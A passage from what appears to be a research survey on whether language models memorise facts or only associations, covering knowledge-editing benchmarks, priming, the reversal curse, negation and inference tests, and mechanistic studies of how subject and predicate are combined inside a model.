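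Benchmarks also use the same name for different scores. In EVOKE, "relation specificity" refers to questions with the same predicate and another subject. In RippleEdits, an older benchmark, it refers to questions about other predicates of the edited subject, as *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes. A good score can therefore rule out subject-triggered errors in RippleEdits but is irrelevant to them in EVOKE. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses a third kind of question, which shares neither subject nor predicate with the edit. After an edit about which fictional universe Superman belongs to, one question is who holds the record for home runs in Major League Baseball.

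The table compares these tests for an edit to Microsoft's founder.

| Question | What it shares with the edit | Names in use | What giving the edit target suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Microsoft founded? | Subject | Subject specificity (EVOKE), relation specificity (RippleEdits) | The subject triggers the target |
| Who founded Amazon? | Predicate | Relation specificity (EVOKE), neighbourhood score | The predicate triggers the target |
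| Who holds the record for home runs? | Neither | Specificity | The target has spread to unrelated queries |

The question "When was Microsoft founded?" can miss milder cases. A model may associate Microsoft with Steve Jobs but give his name only when the question calls for a person, and so still answer this one with a date. Asking who the company's chief executive is would be a stricter test because the answer is also a person. Place of death is a good control for birthplace for the same reason, since both are places.

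### Two facts about one subject

Editing both Microsoft's founder and its headquarters requires the model to distinguish the two predicates. This is the editing equivalent of training with a control fact, and standard methods handle it badly. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports that MEMIT can edit thousands of facts at once with little loss if they concern different subjects. When the researchers rewrote the facts to share one subject, the success rate dropped sharply with only two facts and fell below 50 percent with ten.

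The reason is that two facts about Microsoft have nearly the same key but need different values, *v*₁ and *v*₂. A matrix cannot turn one vector into two different ones. The output with the smallest total squared error is the average, (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2, which may not produce either object.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found that even when edits are made one after the other, a later edit about the same subject damages the earlier one. They compared six methods and saw the effect clearly only in ROME and its successors, which compute the key from the subject. The other methods, including fine-tuning, were less sensitive to whether the facts shared a subject, but were less successful at editing overall.

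*MEMIT-Merge* avoids the conflict by searching for a single value that produces the right object for every edited predicate of a subject. Liu and colleagues report that models edited this way recall the facts perfectly in the wording used for the edit. A single subject vector can therefore serve several predicates, and the later layers must be using the predicate to select the right object. The problem with ordinary edits is that they don't require one value to work for every predicate.

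But the same models often fail to recall the same facts when prompted with a question or an instruction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to fragility. They added random noise to the value vector and found that, on average, an edit of one fact could tolerate noise of size 93 before accuracy fell below 90 percent, while a joint edit could tolerate only 23. Changing a statement into a question or an instruction shifted the layer's output by about 26, slightly more than the joint edit could tolerate. The comparison is rough because rewording, unlike noise, does not shift the output in a random direction.

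If they are right, adding a second fact removed the generic association from the edited wording and left recall tied to that wording. Control facts in ordinary fine-tuning carry the same risk, because a model can learn them by rote.

### A keyword that spreads across its theme

New information can also affect a model's answers to questions about other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this "priming". They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, each leading up to one of 12 keywords, with three keywords for each of four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods). The texts ranged from true statements to nonsense, and one associated joy with the colour vermilion.

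They trained a model on each text separately, including it in 20 to 40 successive batches of other training data. After learning the text about joy, the model was more likely to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Priming was much weaker in prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs. Results were similar for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models.

The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its context before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 tended to spread to other prompts on their theme, while more probable ones caused very little priming. A surprising word presumably needs a larger change to the parameters, which then affects more than the one sentence. Edit targets are also usually objects to which the model assigned a low probability, which may be one reason editing has such wide side effects.

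The priming score is the probability of the keyword after training divided by its probability before, which makes the effect easy to overestimate. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a score of 100, though the model would still hardly ever produce the word.

Priming associates a word with a theme rather than a subject. The prompt "The color of the sand typically is" doesn't mention joy or anything else in the training text, but both call for a colour next. A model that had learned a generic association would answer "vermilion" to any query that mentions joy, whatever the query asks, and the study did not test for this. Priming is closer to a guess based only on the predicate, which the model has picked up in training.

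The finding still matters for tests of generic association, because theme and subject can produce the same error. Suppose a model that has just learned Einstein's birthplace gives "Ulm" as his place of death. His name may have triggered the answer, or the training may have made "Ulm" more likely for any question about a place. Researchers would need to ask the model where other people died to tell which. In EVOKE, ROME's scores for other subjects are low, so a general increase in the answer's likelihood is an unlikely explanation for its errors. The scores for plain fine-tuning are high enough that some of its errors about the edited subject may not be triggered by the subject's name.

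### Do these results apply to ordinary fine-tuning?

Most of this evidence may not apply to the three hypotheses, because it comes from false facts inserted one at a time into old models. The hypotheses are mainly about models that learn many facts together, perhaps several about each subject.

The age of the models is the weaker part of the objection, because the errors also appeared in Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. But the 2026 studies by Liu and colleagues and by Holmov and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet known how a leading model of 2026 would respond to such edits.

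The number of facts does not seem to matter much in itself. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that the errors stayed about as severe when they varied how many edits MEMIT made at once. This would make sense if the errors occur because one object dominates each subject, since a thousand edits about a thousand subjects still give each subject only one object. Sun and colleagues likewise found that two texts with different themes each caused as much priming when learned together as when learned alone.

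Variety matters more, but its effect depends on what is varied. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues added paraphrases of the new fact to the edit, MEMIT did worse on every EVOKE test except the one that used paraphrases, possibly because the model learned to give the target however the sentence was worded. When they instead added five other facts about the same subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, the edited model did better on all the tests of wrongly triggered answers. Some of that improvement came from the added sentences' resemblance to the questions about the edited subject, but the model also improved on tests that they did not resemble.

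So paraphrases, which help against rote memorisation, can encourage generic association if each subject has only one fact. The same might happen in ordinary fine-tuning, where varied wording is the usual remedy for poor recall, and this would be worth checking. The biographies Allen-Zhu and Li used may have avoided the problem because each contained six facts about the same person.

The objection is strongest for training data that already contains controls, such as the places of death in the 2020 experiment. Those controls ruled out generic association as the general explanation for the trained wording, and no editing result contradicts that. Editing results show what can happen without such controls, which many of the later fine-tuning experiments lacked.

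Fine-tuning on many new facts also has side effects, but they are not clearly generic association. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a model's accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93 percent, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training data contained only facts the model already knew, so learning new facts caused the drop. But the drop could come from general forgetting. It would be evidence of generic association only if the wrong answers were objects the model had just learned for the same subjects.

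### Evidence that would favour generic association

A good test would measure how much the subject's name adds to the probability of the object when the predicate is wrong. Let *o* be the object that the model learned for subject *s*, let *p*′ be a different predicate with the same kind of answer, and let *s*′ be a subject that did not appear in training. The subject effect is then

*E* = *P*(*o* | *s*, *p*′) − *P*(*o* | *s*′, *p*′).

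*E* is large if the name triggers the object, but stays near zero if the object has only become more likely for a whole theme, because both probabilities then rise together. Researchers should average the second probability over many untrained names.

A positive *E* is not always a fault, since a model that knows only Einstein's birthplace could sensibly guess that he married in the same town. The evidence for generic association would be stronger if the model had also learned that he died in Princeton, could complete that sentence as it was worded in training, and still answered "Ulm" to several reworded questions about where he died.

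Researchers could also test the cause directly by training a model on invented people with one, two or six facts each, then asking it the same kind of question about every person. If generic association results from one object dominating a subject, *E* should be largest for people with one fact and fall as the number of facts rises. *E* should rise again for people with six facts if one of those facts is repeated a hundred times as often as the others. If *E* were the same for everyone, this explanation would be wrong.

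Prompts that contain only the subject's name are less useful. If the object has a near-zero probability right after the name, as in the token experiment by Wu and colleagues, the name may still trigger the object. Internal evidence would help more, for example if the predicate's words had little influence on the answer in causal tracing, or if reducing attention to the subject's name removed the wrong object, as it did in GPT-J after editing.

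## Fact memorisation: negation, reversal and inference as tests

Heinzerling and Inui counted a fact as memorised if a model could retrieve it from a differently worded query. Later researchers have often expected more, testing whether a model withdraws its answer when the query contains "not", can name the subject when given the object, and can combine one fact with another. A model that passes all these tests has almost certainly learned more than a sentence or a link between two names. Failures are harder to interpret, because each test also requires an ability that has little to do with storing facts.

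### Narrative and referencing text

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argued that models fine-tuned on plain statements mostly learn which words occur together and learn few facts. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital city, and made each city famous for an animal. For example, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and famous for its lion. They then wrote two kinds of training text.

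The narrative text states each fact directly, in about ten wordings, while the referencing text only implies it. In one of the referencing text's three patterns, a passage gives a colour to each of four cities, including Copperton, and then states the colour of Andoria's capital, which matches Copperton's. The colours change from passage to passage. The other two patterns are multiple-choice questions that list Copperton among four cities and give a letter as the answer.

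To find out what the models had learned, Zhang, Li and Wu measured two ratios. With *o* for the right object and *o*′ for another object of the same kind, they are:

- comparison ratio = *P*(*o* | *s*, *p*) / *P*(*o*′ | *s*, *p*);
- negation ratio = *P*(*o* | *s*, *p*) / *P*(*o* | *s*, not *p*).

The comparison ratio is high if the model gives Copperton a higher probability than other cities after "The capital city of Andoria is". The negation ratio is high if the model gives Copperton a much lower probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A negation ratio of 1 means that adding "not" does not change Copperton's probability.

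Zhang, Li and Wu published the logarithms of these ratios. If they are natural logarithms, LLaMA 3 8B gave the right city about 800,000 times the probability of another city after narrative training, but adding "not" changed the right city's probability by only about 0.3 percent. After referencing training, the right city was about 8 times as probable as another city, but about 30 times as probable after "is" as after "is not". LLaMA 3 70B and Gemma 7B showed the same pattern.

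### Co-occurrence that depends on the predicate

As Zhang, Li and Wu describe it, the model trained on the narrative text responds to the subject together with the word for the predicate, and ignores only the negation. This matches neither generic association nor fact memorisation, as the table shows. Their term for what the model learned is "co-occurrence", which sounds like generic association.

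| Query | Generic association | Co-occurrence with subject and predicate word | Fact memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Andoria is ___ | Copperton | Copperton | Copperton |
| The capital city of Andoria is not ___ | Copperton | Copperton | Another city, if the model can process "not" |
| The largest port of Andoria is ___ | Copperton | No recall | No recall |
| Andoria's government sits in ___ | Copperton | No recall | Copperton |

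The results most closely match similarity-based recall, since "not" changes only one word of a familiar sentence. But the two ratios can't confirm this, because each country had only one trained object. A model that relied only on the country's name would also have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio near 1. A third ratio, with a different predicate in place of the negation, would distinguish between the two explanations.

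A model may have stored a fact even if its negation ratio is near 1. The narrative text contained no negated sentences, so training never penalised the model for ignoring "not". The referencing text contained none either, but it never put a city's name straight after "The capital city of Andoria is", so training on it may have left the model's usual handling of such sentences intact. Narrative training may have made Copperton so probable after anything resembling the trained statement that adding "not" could not lower its probability.

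Facts from pretraining would make a good control. If the model still gives "Paris" a much lower probability after "The capital of France is not" once it has been fine-tuned, but does not do the same for Copperton, then it can process negation and the problem lies in how it learned the new fact. If it fails on Paris too, we can't conclude anything about Copperton from the test.

### Using a fact in a further step

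The inference tests are more informative. The table shows LLaMA 3 8B's scores alongside the scores expected from guessing among the trained answers or the listed options.

| Task | Example | Narrative | Referencing | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% | 25% |
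| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% | 5% |
| Comparison | Which is faster, Copperton's famous animal or Northbridge's? | 65.0% | 84.0% | 50% |
| Two-step question | Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% | 5% |

Model size made little difference. After narrative training, LLaMA 3 70B answered 35.0 percent of the two-step questions.

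The referencing-trained copy of LLaMA 3 8B answered most two-step questions, so the model can evidently combine two facts of this kind. The narrative-trained copy could answer simple questions about both facts. The gap between the copies on two-step questions must therefore come from the difference in training, not from the model being too weak to reason.

The narrative-trained copy may still have stored some facts. It scored well above chance on the two-step questions. It also answered every simple question, although its training text consisted of statements, so it passed a mild version of the original criterion. Zhang, Li and Wu's conclusion that it had learned little factual knowledge depends on a stricter criterion, under which a fact has to be usable.

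The referencing text may have taught the model how to use facts, as well as the facts themselves. Predicting the letter or the colour is already a two-step task, because the model has to work out which city is the capital and then look up something else about that city in the passage. Researchers could check this by training one model on referencing text about half of the countries and narrative text about the other half. If its two-step scores rose for the narrative half too, practice at two-step tasks would explain part of the gap.

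Three details of the design make some of the other scores hard to compare:

- Two of the three referencing patterns are multiple-choice questions, and Zhang, Li and Wu themselves note that such training makes the multiple-choice score meaningless.
- The narrative text includes sentences in both orders, such as "Copperton is the capital of Andoria", so the reverse questions do not ask for an order that the model has never seen.
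- The referencing text does not remove co-occurrence altogether. Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, whereas any other city, if the researchers drew the three wrong ones evenly, appears in about 16 percent of them (3 of 19). A model that only counted names could still pick out Copperton.

The advantage of referencing text was smaller for real facts. On MQuAKE-T, a set of recent changes to Wikipedia, Zhang, Li and Wu found that LLaMA 3 8B answered 27.4 percent of the multi-step questions before fine-tuning, 61.3 percent after training on plain statements and 74.6 percent after training on referencing text.

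### Undoing the training layer by layer

Zhang, Li and Wu also tried to locate the two kinds of learning within the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and LLaMA 3 8B has 32. They restored these layers one after another to their state before fine-tuning, once from the first layer upwards and once from the last layer downwards, and tracked when accuracy fell.

In the narrative-trained models, answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, whereas multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. In the referencing-trained models, both kinds of answer depended on changes in the lowest third. The difference within the narrative-trained models suggests that they learned two partly separate things from the same text, one of which was useful only for simple questions.

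This led Zhang, Li and Wu to a method they call active forgetting. They trained the model on narrative text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers, and trained it on the same text again. LLaMA 3 8B's two-step score rose from 38.8 to 51.2 percent, still far below the 92.5 percent it had reached with referencing text.

Another result complicates the division by layer. When they trained only the lowest third of the layers on narrative text, the model still answered every simple question but only 40.5 percent of the two-step ones. The lower layers can evidently also store enough to answer simple questions, so the location of a change doesn't reveal whether the model has learned a fact.

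### The reversal curse

The best-known argument against fact memorisation comes from questions in the reverse direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 facts and the description for another 30, with each fact given in 30 wordings. The training data also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible.

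| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model did not seem to have learned even a weak link in the reverse direction. Given a description, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Berglund and colleagues found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. With only 30 facts per run, they could have missed a small effect, but not a link as strong as the forward one.

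Models already in use showed a milder version of the reversal failure. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

The argument against fact memorisation is that a triple links two entities, so anything that has stored it should be able to start from either one. A database can answer both "Who directed this film?" and "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" from one entry. The model can answer only one of these questions, so on this argument it has not stored the triple. Berglund and colleagues call this a basic failure of logical deduction, but add that this description is a simplification. GPT-4 can easily reverse the forward statement when it appears in the prompt.

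This argument is weak because it assumes that a stored fact must be accessible from both ends. A printed telephone directory contains everybody's number, but finding the owner of a given number means searching the whole book. In the notation used for the three hypotheses, fact memorisation is a function *h*(*s*, *p*) that gives the object, and a system can compute a function without being able to compute its inverse. Berglund and colleagues discuss evidence that language models are like this. When researchers edit a fact in one direction, the other direction does not change, and training sentences influence a model's output far more when their order matches the query's. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A, because that helps to predict B. Adding information about A to the representation of B would not help to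 predict anything in that sentence.

This reply leaves a weaker version of the hypothesis. A model with directional storage has learned to answer every wording of one question, but it has not learned a fact in the sense of a link it can use from either side. Whether this counts as fact memorisation depends partly on the definition, and under Heinzerling and Inui's definition it does.

Some reversed questions are unfair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two names does not always produce a valid inverse. Many people were born in Ulm, so "Who was born in Ulm?" has no single right answer, and a model that always replied "Albert Einstein" would be making a mistake. The invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description fits only one person, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes.

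### Order or meaning?

A model could fail a reversed question because it doesn't understand how two predicates are related, or because the names come in an unfamiliar order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. The text gave both directions of each relation, such as father and son, for most families, but only one direction, such as "A is the father of B", for the test families.

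They could then ask about the test families in two ways. "Who is the son of A?" uses a predicate that the text never applied to this pair, but the answer, B, still comes after A, as it did in training. "Who is the father of B?" uses the trained predicate but reverses the order of the names. Under the best conditions, the models answered more than 95 percent of the questions correctly when the names kept their trained order, but only about 50 percent when the order was reversed. They also did much worse in reverse order with symmetric predicates such as "friend", where reversing the names doesn't change the predicate.

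This is good evidence that reversal failures come from order. It is also evidence for one part of fact memorisation, since the models could apply what they had learned about fathers to a question about sons. But the models were small and were trained only on template text, and Zhu and colleagues did not test reversal in a pretrained model.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, describe a common interpretation of the curse, that models memorise facts without learning the higher-level rules that connect them. On that view, a reversal failure is not evidence against fact memorisation. They also found that changing the training data raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50 percent, so the failure is not inevitable in left-to-right models. Wu and colleagues' smaller improvement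 after training on reversed examples suggests the same.

### A second entry for the reverse question

Success on reversal tests may not show that a model has learned a single, direction-free fact either. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied two training methods that reduce the reversal curse. One is ordinary blank-filling, used with BERT-Large. The other gives Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model, a sentence with a gap and trains it to predict the complete sentence that follows.

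On invented celebrities, BERT-Large answered 86.4 percent of the reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0 percent. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers stopped masking the subjects' names, so that the models never had to predict them. Reading text in both directions was therefore not enough to answer reversed questions. The same probably applies to the 2020 experiment. RoBERTa read both sides of the blank but had to predict only places during training, so there is little reason to expect that it could have named a person from a birthplace.

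Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the internal vectors from which the models predicted the missing name. The vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish forward-reverse pairs from certain other pairs of facts. The researchers concluded that the models had stored each direction of a fact separately.

The training result is stronger evidence for this conclusion than the vectors are. The researchers took each vector just as the model was about to produce an answer. Because the two directions have different answers, the vectors would differ somewhat even if both came from one stored fact. The classifier was also limited to detecting linear patterns, as the paper acknowledges.

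### Four questions about each fact

Larger models fail on reversed questions much less often. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the object after reading the original article up to where the object appears, or could answer a direct question placed after the same text. It counted a fact as known only if the model answered four questions without that text, two asking for the object and two for the subject. For each question, more than half of the gradable answers from eight attempts had to be right.

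GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models at the time, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Such models failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11 to 12 percent when they could reason. A fact that a model can supply only after reading the paragraph that precedes it is close to what the rote hypothesis describes, and resembles the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite but not use.

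However, wording itself had little effect. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. This result meets the original criterion and differs greatly from RoBERTa's results in 2020. The pretraining data probably contained many of these facts in several wordings, so the result does not show what the models would learn from a single sentence.

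GPT-5 still did better on direct questions about encoded facts than on reversed ones, answering 82.9 percent and 74 percent correctly. WikiProfile counts a fact as known only if the model answers both kinds correctly, so it can count a fact as unknown even when the model has stored it in one direction and can retrieve it in that direction under any wording. Its figures for known facts are therefore lower than the original criterion would give.

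When the models could choose from four options, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it, but the result is also compatible with the association being stored in only one direction. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is among the options, a model can start from "Oasis" and retrieve the club in the forward direction. Reasoning before answering, which reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2, could help in the same way, by letting the model propose bands and check each one.

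A model's failure to produce an answer is poor evidence that it has stored nothing. *The Future of Facts* tested eight models with 150 invented facts. During fine-tuning, the models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it themselves. When the answers in the training text were later replaced, the models produced only the new ones but still accepted the old ones as correct. Testing only whether the models could produce the answers would have missed both effects.

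### From triples to ordinary questions

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Large-Scale Knowledge Base*, repeated parts of the 2020 study on a much larger scale. They trained T5 and LLaMA-2 models on 46 million Wikidata triples in a fixed format that used the labels "Subject", "Relation" and "Object" instead of sentence templates. The triples covered 10.5 million entities and 2,157 predicates. Because many entities appear with several predicates, a model could not have memorised all the triples by linking each subject to one object.

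They then tested whether the models could answer ordinary English questions about less well-known facts. After training on about 11,400 such questions, the models answered another 2,900 and did better than models that had not trained on the triples. This shows that training on questions about some facts made other facts accessible in a new form, as it did for most wordings in 2020, although the transfer was not zero-shot.

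He and colleagues also tested models on facts that were missing from the training data but followed from it. Some required combining two triples, such as inferring a novel's language from its author and the author's language. Others required swapping subject and object. The models inferred some facts of each type but had more trouble with the swaps. Increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters did not significantly improve the results. The difference between the two types is a reason not to treat "inference" as a single test of whether a model has learned a fact.

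### Facts that support further learning

A model may also be able to state a fact without being able to learn anything new from it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call such facts inert, and call facts that support further learning active. To tell them apart, they built new facts on top of ones the model already knew, such as that Paris is in Europe and Tokyo is in Asia. They gave each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model to name the emblem of each city in a fictional novel, answering "crab" for Paris and "zebra" for Tokyo, without ever mentioning continents. Finally, they asked for the emblem of Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data. A model can work out that the answer is "crab" only by using what it knows about where these cities are.

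They did this with 70 predicates and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each predicate, they also measured how well a linear classifier could predict the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal vector for the subject before fine-tuning. The classifier's accuracy on subjects it had not seen correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well the new facts generalised. Accuracy at recalling the original facts correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. The correlation with the classifier's accuracy was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, the number of subjects and answers, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text.

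A high correlation is not very surprising, because the classifier and the fine-tuned model have nearly the same task. Each is given some cities with their groups and has to sort other cities into those groups. The weaker correlation with recall is more important here, because it means that good recall of a set of facts does not guarantee that a model can use them for inference.

The fine-tuned models' mistakes are also consistent with this. When a model answered "zebra" for Munich, for example, Mehri and Schütze translated the answer back into "Asia" and checked whether the classifier had ranked Asia highly for Munich. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5 percent of the errors, compared with 8.8 percent after they shuffled the errors. The original model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

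An inert fact could still meet the original criterion. The recall test used one wording per predicate and limited the model to that predicate's answers, so it cannot distinguish fact memorisation from rote memorisation or a good guess. The method also needs several subjects with the same answer, which excludes predicates such as "capital of". It shows which facts a model can build on, not whether the model has stored them.

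### What a convincing demonstration would need

Passing tests of negation, reversal and inference can strengthen the case for fact memorisation, but a failure counts against it only if researchers have ruled out other causes. The table lists the most likely alternatives.

| Failed test | Likely cause other than a missing fact | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The model handles "not" badly | Negated queries about facts that it knew before training |
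| Reversal | The model stores facts from subject to object only | The forward question in several new wordings |
| Inference | The model cannot combine facts of this kind | Each step as a separate question, and the whole inference with the facts in the prompt |

A failed inference can remain ambiguous even after these controls, since researchers have recovered some failed inferences by moving representations inside the model.

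The main evidence should still come from the original criterion, which is that a model can give both the birthplace and the place of death of invented people when the prompts share few words with the training sentences. The test should control for prior knowledge, guessing and similar wording.

Few studies test the remaining part of the hypothesis, abstraction over entities. Researchers could give each invented person two names and train the model on enough text to establish that both refer to the same person. They would then use only the first name when stating the person's birthplace and only the second when stating the place of death. If the model could give both towns under either name, in new wordings, a stored sentence or a link between one particular name and a town would not explain its answers.

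## Where subject and predicate are combined inside the model

Two models can give the same answers to every query but compute them differently. One might retrieve everything it links to Einstein and then pick out a town, while another might look up his birthplace directly. To tell such models apart, researchers examine their internal vectors and change them to see how the answer is affected.

### Copying vectors between prompts

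In a left-to-right model, attention heads and feed-forward layers add their output to each token's vector, and the model predicts the next word from the last token's vector. In "Albert Einstein was born in ___", the last token is "in", so the model must either move Einstein's birthplace to "in" from an earlier token or look it up at "in".

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy a vector from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. This shows whether the information in the vector affects the answer, while a classifier can show only that the vector contains it.

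Suppose a model has been trained on the births and deaths of Einstein and Marie Curie. Researchers copy the vector at the last token of "Marie Curie died in", halfway through the layers, and substitute it at the last token of "Albert Einstein was born in", in the same layer. Fact memorisation predicts that the model will output "Princeton", because the predicate has changed but the name in the prompt has not. Generic association predicts that the output will still be "Ulm". Rote memorisation predicts no reliable answer, because the mixture matches no trained sentence. The choice of layer matters, because in a late layer the copied vector may already contain the town where Curie died. These predictions follow less strictly from the hypotheses than the behavioural ones do, because none of the hypotheses specifies a mechanism.

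### Adding up partial evidence

Mor Geva and colleagues proposed an influential account of recall in 2023, summarised in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026). In their account, the model first adds attributes to the vector at the subject's name, then brings information about the predicate to the last token, and then extracts the matching attribute there.

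Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the extraction is less selective than this suggests. They studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a small handwritten set of facts that it already knew. Because the model's components all add to the same vector, each word's final score is approximately a sum of their contributions. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each attention head had contributed, and from which part of the prompt. They found three kinds of head:

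- Subject heads raise the scores of words linked to the subject, whatever the predicate. One raised "basketball" even when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan was from.
- Relation heads raise the scores of many objects that suit the predicate, such as a range of countries, whoever the subject is.
- Mixed heads do both.

Feed-forward layers at the last token also raised the scores of suitable objects in general. Subject heads alone would produce generic association, and relation heads alone would produce guesses based only on the predicate. The correct object tends to score highest because both kinds of head raise its score.

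The table uses invented scores to show how this could work. Einstein's name adds 3 points to everything linked to him, and each predicate adds 2 points to every object of a suitable kind.

| Candidate | From "Albert Einstein" | Total after "was born in" | Total after "worked in the field of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulm | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Princeton | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| physics | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| London | 0 | 2 | 0 |
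| chemistry | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The model correctly answers "physics" when asked for Einstein's field and switches to a town when asked where he was born. These answers would look confident, because a lead of 2 points makes one word about seven times as probable as another. But Ulm and Princeton get the same score, because nothing in the sum links each town to its event.

Whether this counts as fact memorisation depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The model's answer depends on both subject and predicate, and it would stay the same if the question were reworded, provided the model recognised what kind of object the new wording required. However, the model has stored only that Einstein is linked to Ulm, Princeton and physics, and that people are born in towns. This seems closer to generic association with a filter for the kind of answer.

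A plain sum can break the tie for some people, but not for everyone. Let *a*(*s*, *o*) be the points that subject *s* adds to object *o*, and *b*(*p*, *o*) the points that predicate *p* adds. For Einstein, Ulm must beat Princeton after "born in", and Princeton must beat Ulm after "died in":

- *a*(Einstein, Ulm) + *b*(born, Ulm) > *a*(Einstein, Princeton) + *b*(born, Princeton);
- *a*(Einstein, Princeton) + *b*(died, Princeton) > *a*(Einstein, Ulm) + *b*(died, Ulm).

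Adding the two lines cancels Einstein's own points and leaves

*b*(born, Ulm) + *b*(died, Princeton) > *b*(born, Princeton) + *b*(died, Ulm).

Someone born in Princeton who died in Ulm would need the opposite inequality. No set of scores can satisfy both inequalities, so a model that answers correctly about both people must combine subject and predicate in some way other than adding their separate contributions.

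Researchers could therefore strengthen the control facts by including such mirrored pairs of people. Without them, a sum could succeed if, for example, birthplaces and places of death came from two separate lists of towns.

The heads in Pythia do not form a plain sum of this kind. Mixed heads use both parts of the prompt, and Chughtai and colleagues note that the predicate sometimes changes how strongly a subject head attends to the name. Either effect could let the model tell a birthplace from a place of death. But their main examples concern sports, countries and capital cities, for which a plain sum would often be enough.

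### Selecting one of several stored objects

The model could instead keep a subject's objects in separate slots and use the predicate to choose a slot. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) proved that a one-layer model can store facts this way, and found that small models learn something similar in training. Every predicate had the same set of possible objects, so the model could not use the predicate to narrow down the possible answers. The vector for each subject combined all of its objects, each encoded differently according to its predicate, and a small feed-forward network extracted the one matching the predicate in the query.

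Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether the network was storing the facts itself by freezing it and replacing the subjects' vectors with ones that encoded new random facts. The network retrieved these facts without further training, so it had learned a general way to select an object by predicate. For predicates, this would satisfy the demanding reading of fact memorisation. However, the models were tiny and received each subject and predicate as a single symbol, so the experiment could not test whether retrieval still works when a fact is reworded.

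Ordinary models also show some evidence of selection. Niwa and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Changing the predicate altered which heads read the subject's name far more than changing the year did. They then removed what the most predicate-sensitive heads had read from the name, and found that these heads helped produce the correct answer. The predicate therefore affects what the model takes from the subject, as well as raising the scores of suitable objects.

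The same study shows that a model can choose between objects of the same kind. Ronaldo's club, for example, was Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. When the researchers copied the vector at the subject's name from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the score of the first year's object rose and the score of the second year's object fell. The scores of objects from other years hardly changed. But the year came before the name in these prompts, so it could affect the name's vector directly, whereas the predicate in "Albert Einstein was born in" comes after the name and cannot.

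### The last token of the predicate

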